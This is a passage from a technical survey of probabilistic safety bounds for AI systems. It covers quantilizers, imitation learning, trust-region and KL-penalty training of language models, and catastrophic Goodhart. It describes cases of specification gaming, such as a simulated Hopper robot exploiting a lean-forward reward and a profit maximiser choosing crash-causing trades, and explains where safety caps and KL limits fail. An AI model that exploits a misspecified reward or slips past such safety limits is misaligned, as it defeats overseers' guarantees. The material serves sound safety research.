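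*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) gave a condition that rules out such jumps for pairs at distance 0. The condition is that the runs can be paired so that, with probability 1, they eventually meet in the same state. After that, any error in the probabilities affects both runs equally. Fatmi and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient, and extend the analysis to pairs at any distance. Their algorithm checks for jumps in polynomial time, and in their experiments this added little to the time needed to compute the distance. If a pair passes, small enough errors in the transition probabilities won't make its distance jump, but continuity alone doesn't establish how small the errors have to be.

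## Safety guarantees that cap how much likelier an event can become

Bounds based on total variation need a known ceiling on the loss. A cap on the importance weight works without one. Suppose P(x)/Q(x) never exceeds M. Then for any event A, summing over the outcomes in A gives

P(A) = Σ P(x) ≤ Σ M · Q(x) = M · Q(A),

and for any cost c(x) that is never negative, summing over all outcomes gives

E_P[c] = Σ P(x) c(x) ≤ Σ M · Q(x) c(x) = M · E_Q[c].

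If trusted behaviour causes a disaster in one episode per million and M is 100, the new policy causes one in at most one episode per 10,000. The inequality covers every event, so nobody has to describe the disaster in advance.

Under the cap, any outcome with Q(x) = 0 must also have P(x) = 0, so P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The cap also keeps D(P‖Q) at or below log M, because the average log weight can't exceed the largest one. But a small D(P‖Q) doesn't guarantee that every weight is small. With a one-in-a-billion catastrophe in the plant model, D(P‖Q) was tiny but the largest weight was 1,000,000.

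### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) builds the cap into how an AI system chooses actions. It uses a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and a utility function, which scores actions but may leave out things people care about. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, with probability proportional to its base probability.

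A quantilizer gives each action it keeps probability Q(a)/q, except that the action at the cut-off may get less. All other actions get probability zero. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution Q, so M = 1/q. One can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 actions from Q, ranking them and picking one of the top 100 at random.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of a human trader's trades would cause a crash, and those trades also have the highest expected profit. A system that maximises profit would choose one of them every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so once in 10,000 trades. With q set to one in a million,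 it would be as dangerous as the maximiser.

No policy with the same cap has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the best actions the highest probability the cap allows and continues down the ranking until no probability is left. Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap, with M = N. It can return an answer only if one of its N draws produces it, which happens with probability at most N · Q(x).

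### Harm must be rare under the base

The guarantee only caps the probability of harm at M times its probability under the base distribution. If the base causes harm 2 percent of the time and M is 100, the bound is 2, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

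By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million episodes without a disaster to confirm that a base causes one less than once in a million episodes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm meant to speed up this kind of measurement. The algorithm first searches the continuations of a prompt that look most likely to become harmful, and computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful output. A lower bound can show that a base is too dangerous, but it can't show that a base is safe enough for the capped-ratio guarantee, which needs an upper bound.

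A quantilizer can also do badly when its base does well on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits performance into a stated reward, which the system can observe, and a hidden reward, which it can't. Suppose 99 percent of the base's actions have a hidden reward of 1 and the other 1 percent have a hidden reward of −99, so the average is zero. If the harmful actions have the highest stated reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only those and loses 99 each time. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem allows exactly this loss. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

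Carey also proves that if hidden costs have an upper limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation, not from a quantilizer in between. If neither has an upper limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

The caps also multiply across repeated decisions. Suppose the base enters random digits on a six-digit lock and opens it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each digit separately can pick the highest-scoring digit every time. Each digit is at most ten times as likely as before, but the combined cap is 10⁶, so the lock can open on every attempt. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole six-digit sequence keeps the cap at 10. Choosing separately is safe only if the total harm is a sum of harms from unrelated decisions, because the expected total is then still at most ten times the base's.

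### Replacing the base with a learned imitation

The true base is usually unavailable. Engineers have recordings of a demonstrator, Q, and train an imitator, Q̂, to behave similarly. A quantilizer P built on the imitator then satisfies

P(a)/Q(a) = (P(a)/Q̂(a)) · (Q̂(a)/Q(a)) ≤ (1/q) · (Q̂(a)/Q(a)).

The algorithm guarantees the factor 1/q. The remaining ratio depends on how the imitator is wrong.

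Suppose an imitator omits actions that the demonstrator takes with combined probability m, and takes the others in the right proportions. The probability of each remaining action then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m). If m is 0.1 and q is 0.01, the cap rises from 100 to about 111. Such an omission merely restricts the imitator, although it may remove the best action. The omission becomes dangerous if it removes what the demonstrator nearly always does. If an operator closes a valve in 99.9 percent of emergencies and the imitator omits that action, every other response to an emergency becomes 1,000 times as likely.

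An imitator may also give some probability, however small, to an action that the demonstrator never takes. The ratio Q̂(a)/Q(a) is then infinite, and so is the cap. Carey states a theorem of Taylor's that any such policy is arbitrarily bad under some hidden reward consistent with the demonstrator's performance.

| | Omitted action | Invented action |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability | positive | zero |
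| Imitator's probability | zero | positive |
| D(demonstrator‖imitator) | infinite | can be tiny |
| D(imitator‖demonstrator) | can be tiny | infinite |
| Cap relative to the demonstrator | rises by 1/(1 − m) | lost |

Maximum-likelihood training minimises D(demonstrator‖imitator), so it heavily penalises the omission of any recorded action and barely penalises invention. Suppose the imitator gives a share ε of its probability to invented actions and is otherwise correct, so that Q̂(a) = (1 − ε) Q(a) for every action the demonstrator takes. Then

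D(Q‖Q̂) = log(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ ε.

A KL divergence of 0.001 nats, which most people would consider excellent, therefore allows up to about 0.1 percent of the imitator's probability to be on invented actions.

A quantilizer can magnify this share by a factor of 1/q. If the invented actions score highly, they can make up 10 percent of its choices when q is 0.01 and all of them when q is 0.001. They may well score highly, since the utility function is least reliable for actions nobody has tried. The divergence in the other direction would be infinite, but computing it requires the demonstrator's exact probabilities. A recording doesn't show whether the demonstrator would never take an action or just hasn't taken it yet.

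Carey tested learned quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training neural networks on the demonstrations with the highest stated reward. In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper was supposed to move forward without falling, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward. In all three tasks, a system that maximised the stated reward got a high score by exploiting it, but did worse on the true objective than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

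These results do not test the guarantee, which, as Carey notes, covers an exact quantilizer and not a learned approximation. The Hopper agent probably took actions outside the base distribution's support constantly, because its networks predicted joint movements of −1, 0 or 1 and the agent then used the average prediction, which could be a value such as 0.3. The averaging was probably harmless for a simulated robot, but it means the guarantee does not cover the task where quantilization worked best.

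### An imitator that underestimates every action

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed to avoid actions the demonstrator wouldn't take. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it considers the models whose weights are high enough, according to a threshold α, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. The leftover probability, θ, is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action instead.

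If the true demonstrator is among the models considered, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so it can't take an action the demonstrator would never take. When the imitator defers to the demonstrator, the demonstrator chooses the action. An action's total probability in a single step is therefore at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, which is at most double.

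Over a long run these factors multiply. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over an unlimited run has a finite expected value, so requests for help become rarer. The sum of θ can still keep growing, so this argument doesn't give a single M that holds for every run length. Their main safety theorem gives a weaker guarantee for runs of fixed length. It bounds the probability of any event under the imitator, and the bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, though slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm.

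In the toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, one of whom might insist on a Michelin star. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about three in eight required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because with these settings its bound is below 1 only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below roughly e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹. But if the agent never recommends a restaurant without a star to a particular client, the imitator won't either, as long as it keeps considering the true model.

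That depends on the assumption that the true demonstrator is on the list with a positive prior weight, w. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well the model fits the data, so a weight that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the imitator observes. If w is positive, the weighted average of all the models gives every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the true model gives it, so the ratio of the true model's probability to the average's is capped at 1/w. Under their assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w. In the toy example, α is 10⁻¹⁴ and w is about one in 531,000, so the bound is about five in a billion. Lowering α reduces it further but makes the imitator ask for help more often.

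A list of computer models is unlikely to include an exact copy of a human being, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming it does is often unrealistic. If every model on the list gives a probability of 0.001 to a command that the real operator would never issue, the lowest probability is also 0.001, so the imitator will sometimes issue the command. They think it plausible that some form of the guarantee still holds if the best available model rarely causes bad events, but they leave this open.

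### Allowing a small exception

An exact cap fails if even one outcome in a billion lacks support. The standard relaxation requires only that, for every event A,

P(A) ≤ M · Q(A) + δ.

Differential privacy uses this condition to limit how much one person's data can affect a program's output. There, P and Q are the distributions of the output with and without that person's data, and M is usually written as e to the power of a privacy parameter.

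The smallest δ that works for a given M comes from taking A to be all outcomes whose ratio exceeds M:

δ = Σ max(P(x) − M · Q(x), 0).

An outcome outside the support of Q contributes its whole probability to δ, so δ is at least the missing mass, however large M is. When M is 1, δ is the total variation. δ counts only the part of an outcome's probability above the cap, whereas the coverage profile counts the full probability of outcomes whose ratio reaches a threshold.

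To bound a cost that lies between 0 and L, split P into the part below the cap and the excess. The part below the cap costs at most M times as much as under Q. The excess has a total probability of δ and costs at most L wherever it falls, so

E_P[c] ≤ M · E_Q[c] + δ · L.

Suppose trusted operation of the plant causes the catastrophe once in a million days, and the catastrophe's loss is 1 million, so the expected loss is 1 per day. With M = 100, the cap allows a new policy an expected loss of up to 100 per day. If δ is 0.001, the risk the cap doesn't cover can add as much as 1,000 per day, ten times the capped amount. Like the total-variation bound, this bound requires the loss to have a maximum.

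Learned imitation makes δ larger. If the imitator has a share ε of invented actions and is otherwise correct, then Q̂(A) ≤ Q(A) + ε, and the quantilizer satisfies

P(A) ≤ Q̂(A)/q ≤ Q(A)/q + ε/q.

With a KL divergence of 0.001 nats and q = 0.01, δ is about 0.1, so the unprotected risk at the plant is about 100,000. Reducing that risk to 100 would require a KL divergence of about one millionth of a nat. In Cohen and colleagues' work, the probability α/w of dropping the true model also acts as a δ, because their theorem doesn't cover what happens after the model is dropped.

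### Caps for language models

A language model can compute the probability of any text it might generate, so a program can check the ratio between two models before it releases an answer. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this to keep a chatbot on a topic such as medicine. They train a small guide model only on texts about the topic. A large general model then proposes an answer, and their method, VALID, accepts it only if the large model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and k is a chosen threshold. After T rejections it declines to answer. For any prompt, the probability of giving a particular answer y is therefore at most

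2^(kN) · T · (guide's probability of y).

The guide never sees the prompt, so a user can't change this bound by rewording a request.

Ideally, the guide would give forbidden texts zero probability, so the chatbot could never produce them. A trained guide gives them small positive probabilities instead, so the guarantee depends on how small these are. The allowed ratio also grows exponentially with text length. At k = 5.35, the setting that best separated medical from other answers, each extra token multiplies it by about 41. The bound on a text's probability therefore becomes tighter for longer texts only if the guide gives their tokens an average probability below about 1/41.

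On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent. The score fell to 66.7 percent when Emde and colleagues required a bound of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set, and to 47.7 percent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Because these bounds apply to each answer separately, a harmful answer with 100,000 possible wordings could still have a total probability of 1 under the 10⁻⁵ bound. Emde and colleagues say that bounding the total is intractable because there are too many forbidden texts to list.

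Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, bound the total probability of any set of unsafe outputs and don't need to know which model is trustworthy. They assume that at least s of k models are safe. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

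In each round, the algorithm therefore returns a given output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. It abstains after R rounds without an acceptance, so the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe output, 50 rounds give a risk of at most one in 20,000. If both safe models give an output zero probability, the algorithm never returns it, even if the third model always produces it.

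Support mismatch between the safe models makes the algorithm abstain rather than produce unsafe outputs. The overlap between two safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If the overlap is at least 0.2, the chance that the algorithm abstains after 50 rounds is at most 0.5 percent. But Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so the method suits short, tightly specified answers better than essays. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking acceptance probabilities and excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

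Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the cap from data. They start with a safe policy and a new one, and construct a policy proportional to

min(new policy's probability, β · safe policy's probability).

They then raise β until the estimated risk, calculated by reweighting data from the safe policy, reaches a chosen tolerance. Their theorem assumes that both policies give nonzero probability to the same actions. They suggest ensuring this by mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one. That gives the new policy some probability on every action the safe policy can take, but it doesn't remove the actions that only the new policy can take. The formula removes those, because the minimum is zero wherever the safe policy's probability is zero.

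β is not the true cap, because the probabilities that remain after the formula is applied must be scaled up to sum to one. Suppose the safe policy takes action A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent, while the new policy takes B 1 percent of the time and an invented action C 99 percent. After mixing in 0.1 percent of the safe policy and setting β to 1, the formula removes C and leaves about 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B. Scaling these up makes B about 91 percent likely, or 91 times as likely as under the safe policy.

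The risk estimate uses the scaled-up probabilities, so it accounts for this increase if B's harm appears in the data. To cover harm that hasn't appeared, the method adds an imaginary observation with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. This requires a ceiling on the loss, which the plain capped-ratio inequality doesn't need. The guarantee includes an error term that grows with that ceiling and with how much β would change if one record were replaced. At the plant, with a tolerance of 1,000 and an average relative change of 0.001, the error term is also about 1,000.

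Caps usually limit what a system can achieve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimisation across the board significantly reduces performance and is unlikely to be worth that loss as a safety measure. The drop in VALID's medical score fits that view, but Prinster and colleagues found an exception. They used a small language model to search for sequences in a synthetic task resembling protein design. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals became infeasible. Caps that tolerated more than 60 percent infeasible proposals gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. An infeasible proposal in this task wastes one evaluation, so the experiment gives little indication of how much performance would be lost if the tolerance had to be one in a million.

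## Limiting policy updates by KL divergence

A cap limits the probability ratio of every outcome. Reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a policy by trial and error, more often limit the average log ratio, which is a KL divergence. They differ in which direction of the divergence they use, and the direction determines whether it becomes infinite when the new policy takes an action the old one never took.

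### The trust-region bound

Reinforcement learning updates its policy many times, each time using data gathered with the old policy. A large update can therefore take the agent into situations that the data cover poorly. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) bounds the error this can cause and introduces TRPO, an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last.

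The bound uses the advantage A(s,a). This is the extra reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. Averaged over the old policy's own actions, the advantage is zero. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. TRPO estimates the new policy's value as

L(new) = value(old) + Σ ρ_old(s) · π_new(a|s) · A(s,a), summed over states and actions.

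Here ρ_old(s) is the discounted number of visits the old policy makes to state s. The exact formula needs the new policy's visits, which nobody has observed yet. Schulman and colleagues prove that

value(new) ≥ L(new) − 4γ · A_max · α² / (1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage and α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state.

The proof pairs runs of the two policies, much like the derivation of the simulation lemma. Both runs use the same random seed, so in any given state the policies pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The new policy's average advantage in a state comes only from the choices on which they differ, so its absolute value is at most 2α · A_max. L is correct until the runs separate, which happens by step t with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. An error therefore requires two disagreements, one that leads to a different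 state and another in the choice of action there, so the penalty contains α² instead of α.

The argument so far does not divide by a probability. KL divergence enters only at the end, when Schulman and colleagues use a form of Pinsker's inequality to replace α² with the maximum of D(old‖new) over states. D(new‖old) would also work, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses it for its limit.

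The penalty that guarantees improvement is too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99, it equals 39,600 · A_max times the divergence, so a divergence of 0.000025 nats gives a penalty of about A_max, the largest advantage. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and limits D(old‖new), averaged over the states the old policy visits, to 0.01. With this limit, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward.

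### Actions the old policy never took

Suppose the new policy gives total probability m to actions the old policy never takes and scales down the probabilities of all other actions by the same factor. Then D(old‖new) is log(1/(1 − m)), as it is for an imitator that invents actions. A limit of 0.01 nats allows m to reach 0.00995, so the new policy can choose actions the old policy never takes almost 1 percent of the time.

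TRPO cannot detect this from its data. It estimates L by multiplying the advantage of each recorded action by π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). In this example every recorded ratio is 1 − m and the recorded advantages average to zero, so the estimate predicts no change. The true change in the sum is m times the average advantage of the untried actions. If each of those actions loses the plant 1,000,000, the estimate omits a loss of about 9,950 per decision.

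Schulman and colleagues also replace advantages with plain expected returns, arguing that this shifts the objective by a constant. That is true only if the ratios average one. Otherwise the shift is (1 − m)V, where m is the missing mass and V is the old policy's expected return. Because this shift varies with m, the result depends on the zero point of the reward, as inverse-propensity estimates do.

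The theorem still holds, because its L includes every action and total variation stays finite. An engineer who knows A_max can also correct for the actions missing from the data. The missing term is at most m · A_max per step, which adds up to about A_max over a whole run when γ = 0.99 and m = 0.00995. If the advantages are unbounded, neither the correction nor the theorem gives a finite bound.

Averaging over states loosens the limit further. A state that accounts for 0.1 percent of visits can have a divergence of 10 nats without the average exceeding a limit of 0.01. With a divergence that large, the new policy can put 99.995 percent of its probability in that state on untried actions. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves a worst-case guarantee for the averaged limit, again using total variation.

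Exact zeros did not arise in the TRPO experiments. The robot policies sampled movements from Gaussian distributions, which give every movement a positive density. But one robot gathered 50,000 steps of data per update, and a batch that size has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing an action with probability one in a billion. For such an action, the estimate is correct when averaged over many batches but wrong for almost every individual batch, because the action doesn't appear in it.

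Reversing the divergence helps somewhat. D(new‖old) is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that has zero probability under the old one, so any finite limit rules out such actions. If the old policy gives an action a probability of one in a billion, a limit of 0.01 on D(new‖old) lets the new policy take it up to about 0.08 percent of the time, compared with almost 1 percent under TRPO's limit.

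Sampling actions from a different distribution can fix the estimate. One variant of TRPO repeatedly resets a simulator to the same state and tries several actions there. On Atari games, it chose those actions uniformly at random, so the importance ratio was defined for every action. This method requires a system that can be reset and in which it is acceptable to try any action.

### PPO's clipping

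Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the explicit limit with a simpler device. Their method, PPO, computes the ratio r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) for each recorded action and maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end and ε is typically 0.2. If an action did better than expected, raising its ratio above 1.2 earns nothing more. If it did worse, lowering its ratio below 0.8 earns nothing more. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping had an average normalised score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best KL penalty and −0.39 for an objective with neither.

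Clipping resembles a cap with M = 1.2, but it doesn't guarantee that ratios stay at or below 1.2. It only removes the incentive to move a recorded ratio further outside the permitted range, and an update made for other reasons can still move it. Unrecorded actions have no ratio to clip. A new policy could shift 20 percent of its probability to untried actions and scale everything else down evenly, which would leave every recorded ratio at 0.8, inside the permitted range.

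Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe clipping as a noisy substitute for a limit on total variation. They use the identity

total variation = ½ · E_old[ |r − 1| ],

so each recorded ratio is a one-sample estimate of the distance. The identity needs the old policy to cover the new one. In the example above, the right-hand side gives 0.1, but the true total variation is 0.2, because half of the missing mass drops out of the average.

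Even with full coverage, a single ratio can be misleading. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the ratio of 100 triggers clipping although hardly any probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and is not clipped, even though 19 percent of the probability has moved. They replace the ratio test with a direct estimate of total variation or KL divergence and report faster and more stable training. For safety, however, the large ratio on the rare token may be the more important warning, because a rare catastrophe can become 100 times as likely while barely changing total variation.

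Qi and colleagues also restate the trust-region bound for texts of at most T tokens, without discounting. The penalty becomes 2R · T(T − 1) · α², where R is the largest absolute reward and α is the total variation per token. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, an α of 0.0007 gives a penalty of almost 1, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous even though few people would notice the difference.

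### The penalty for leaving the base model

When companies train language models from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score highly, while penalising it for departing from the base model it started as. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β · D(π‖Q).

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π is the new model, Q is the base model and β is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is KL(π‖Q), so it is infinite if the new model can produce an answer that has zero probability under the base model.

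The best policy has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/Q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z − β · D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π*. For each answer y, π*(y) is the base probability Q(y) times an exponential of the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If Q(y) is zero, π*(y) is also zero, however large the finite reward.

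Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, treat the case where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. They explicitly restrict the new model to be absolutely continuous with respect to the base. If the base answers correctly with probability c, the optimum does so with probability

c · e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c · e^(1/β)).

With β = 0.1, a success rate of one in 1,000 rises to 96 percent, but a rate of one in a billion rises only to about 0.002 percent. Lowering β can bring any positive rate as close to 100 percent as desired, but a rate of zero stays at zero whatever the value of β.

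### How much a KL budget allows

A limit on D(π‖Q) also limits the probability of any event, though not by much. Let the event have probability q under the base and p under the new model. Merging all outcomes into two groups, the event and everything else, can't increase the divergence, so

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D.

The terms p log p and (1 − p) log(1 − p) add up to at least −log 2, and the term containing 1 − q is never negative. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

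p ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/q).

With D = 10 nats and q one in a billion, the bound is (10 + 0.69)/20.7, or about 52 percent. Some policy comes close to this bound, because merging outcomes doesn't lower the divergence when all ratios within each group are equal. The next table gives solutions to the exact inequality for other cases and adds a cap of e¹⁰, about 22,000, on every ratio.

| Limit | Base probability 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
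|---|---|---|---|
| D(π‖Q) = 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| D(π‖Q) = 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| D(π‖Q) = 10 nats | 76% | 52% | 39% |
| Every ratio at most e¹⁰ | 2.2% | 0.002% | 0.000002% |

If the base model's probability of the event, q, falls by a factor of a thousand, the maximum probability allowed by a 10-nat limit only falls from 52 to 39 percent, because the bound depends on the logarithm of q. Under the cap, the same change lowers the maximum by a factor of a thousand. Ten nats is not a large divergence for a text. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

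### Protection or barrier

The infinite penalty on outputs to which the base model assigns zero probability can be a safeguard. If the base model never gives a certain instruction to a machine, a new model that keeps the divergence finite never gives it either, even if nobody foresaw the danger. Violations are also easy to detect, because training computes the log ratio on the new model's own outputs, and this ratio is infinite the first time the new model produces an output the base model rules out. This protection is most useful when people have used the base model for a long time and the outputs it rules out reflect caution.

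But the base model may also leave something out because it never learned it. If a proof needs a step the base never writes, no reward will make the new model write it. The KL penalty then excludes a useful step along with the unwanted outputs it was meant to exclude, because it depends only on the probabilities the two models assign. An engineer can extend the base first, for example by training it on demonstrations that contain the missing step, but needs a source for those demonstrations.

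Some training methods periodically make the current model the new base. Outputs with exactly zero probability remain impossible, since each base can produce only what the previous one could. But if the probabilities are small and positive, the model can gradually drift from the original base without a fixed limit, and any safety argument then has to be based on the latest base instead of the one people originally tested.

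### Catastrophic Goodhart

Absolute continuity doesn't guarantee that the KL penalty is sufficient. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a reward that equals true utility plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result depends on how fast the probability of extreme rewards falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

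They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base, some policy has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. To construct it, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, without changing relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. The average reward rises by about c or more. If the base exceeds t with probability F(t), the cost is approximately

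(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) ).

Suppose F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 1,000. At t = one million, one in 1,000 of the policy's answers gets an extreme reward, and the KL divergence is about 0.034 nats. At t = one billion, one in a million does, and the divergence falls to about 0.00005 nats. Expected reward rises by at least about 1,000 in both cases. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 1,000 nats however high the threshold t is.

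If the extreme rewards come from the error and utility is light-tailed, nearly all of this gain is false. The policy behaves like the base in almost every answer, so its average utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. Every output of the new policy has positive probability under the base, so there is no support mismatch. The importance weights are finite but enormous on a rare set of outcomes that accounts for the whole reward, as they would be for a catastrophe to which a model gives one chance in a billion.

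When the tails are light, Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting the divergence also limits the change in the average, and that this change goes to zero as the divergence does. If utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weight β goes to zero. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice, and that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a bell curve and the reward is exact except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has a large random error. Selecting for very high rewards then mostly picks answers from that range, so average utility can't rise much above 1.

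They examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, which implies light tails, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. Sampling can easily miss an extreme tail, so they also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against a base average of 0.33, but was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

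That is reassuring about those two models and the sequences the search reached. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, that later reward models may have heavier tails, and that training may not find the low-divergence policies in their proof. A bounded reward rules out the proof's construction, but it can distort the goal. For example, clipping a trading program's rewards can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, so the program has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

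### Practical support

An ordinary language model gives every token a probability above zero, because its last step, the softmax function, exponentiates scores. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether a model finds a correct answer within a realistic number of attempts. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

For each question, let s be the probability that one sampled answer passes the check. A question is accessible at level ε if s exceeds ε. Because s is unknown, a model's empirical support is defined as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once in n attempts. A question is in this set with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Comparing a model before and after training sorts the questions into those both versions solve, those only the trained version solves (gained), those only the original solves (lost), and those neither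 solves.

For models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the experiments used 4,096 or 8,192 sampled answers to each mathematics question, and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks. At each step the sampler discarded the least likely tokens, with a combined probability of up to 5 percent, so the sampled answers came from a distribution that gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

In the comparison with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had undergone unusually long reinforcement learning, there were 3,404 questions:

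| | Mathematics | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by both | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
| Gained by training | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Lost by training | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| Solved by neither | 127 | 666 | 793 |

Total losses exceeded total gains for every model pair tested, though one of the 14-billion-parameter models had only 23 losses to 16 gains. Sampling noise alone can move a question with a rare correct answer in or out of the observed set, but between two equally capable models it should produce about as many gains as losses. Noise is therefore very unlikely to explain a result of 175 losses to 48 gains.

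Single-attempt accuracy improved at the same time. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL version answered 96 percent of questions correctly on the first attempt, while the base model answered 12 percent, and both reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 percent, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40 percent of the questions and the trained model 30 percent.

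A gained question doesn't prove that training created a new ability, because the base model may still solve it at a low rate. After 8,192 failures, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate is still about one in 2,700. Likewise, the trained model may still solve lost questions, but at a lower rate than before. Someone who draws only a few answers can still be very unlikely to get a correct one to a gained question from the base model, or to a lost question from the trained model.

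### Objections to the leash

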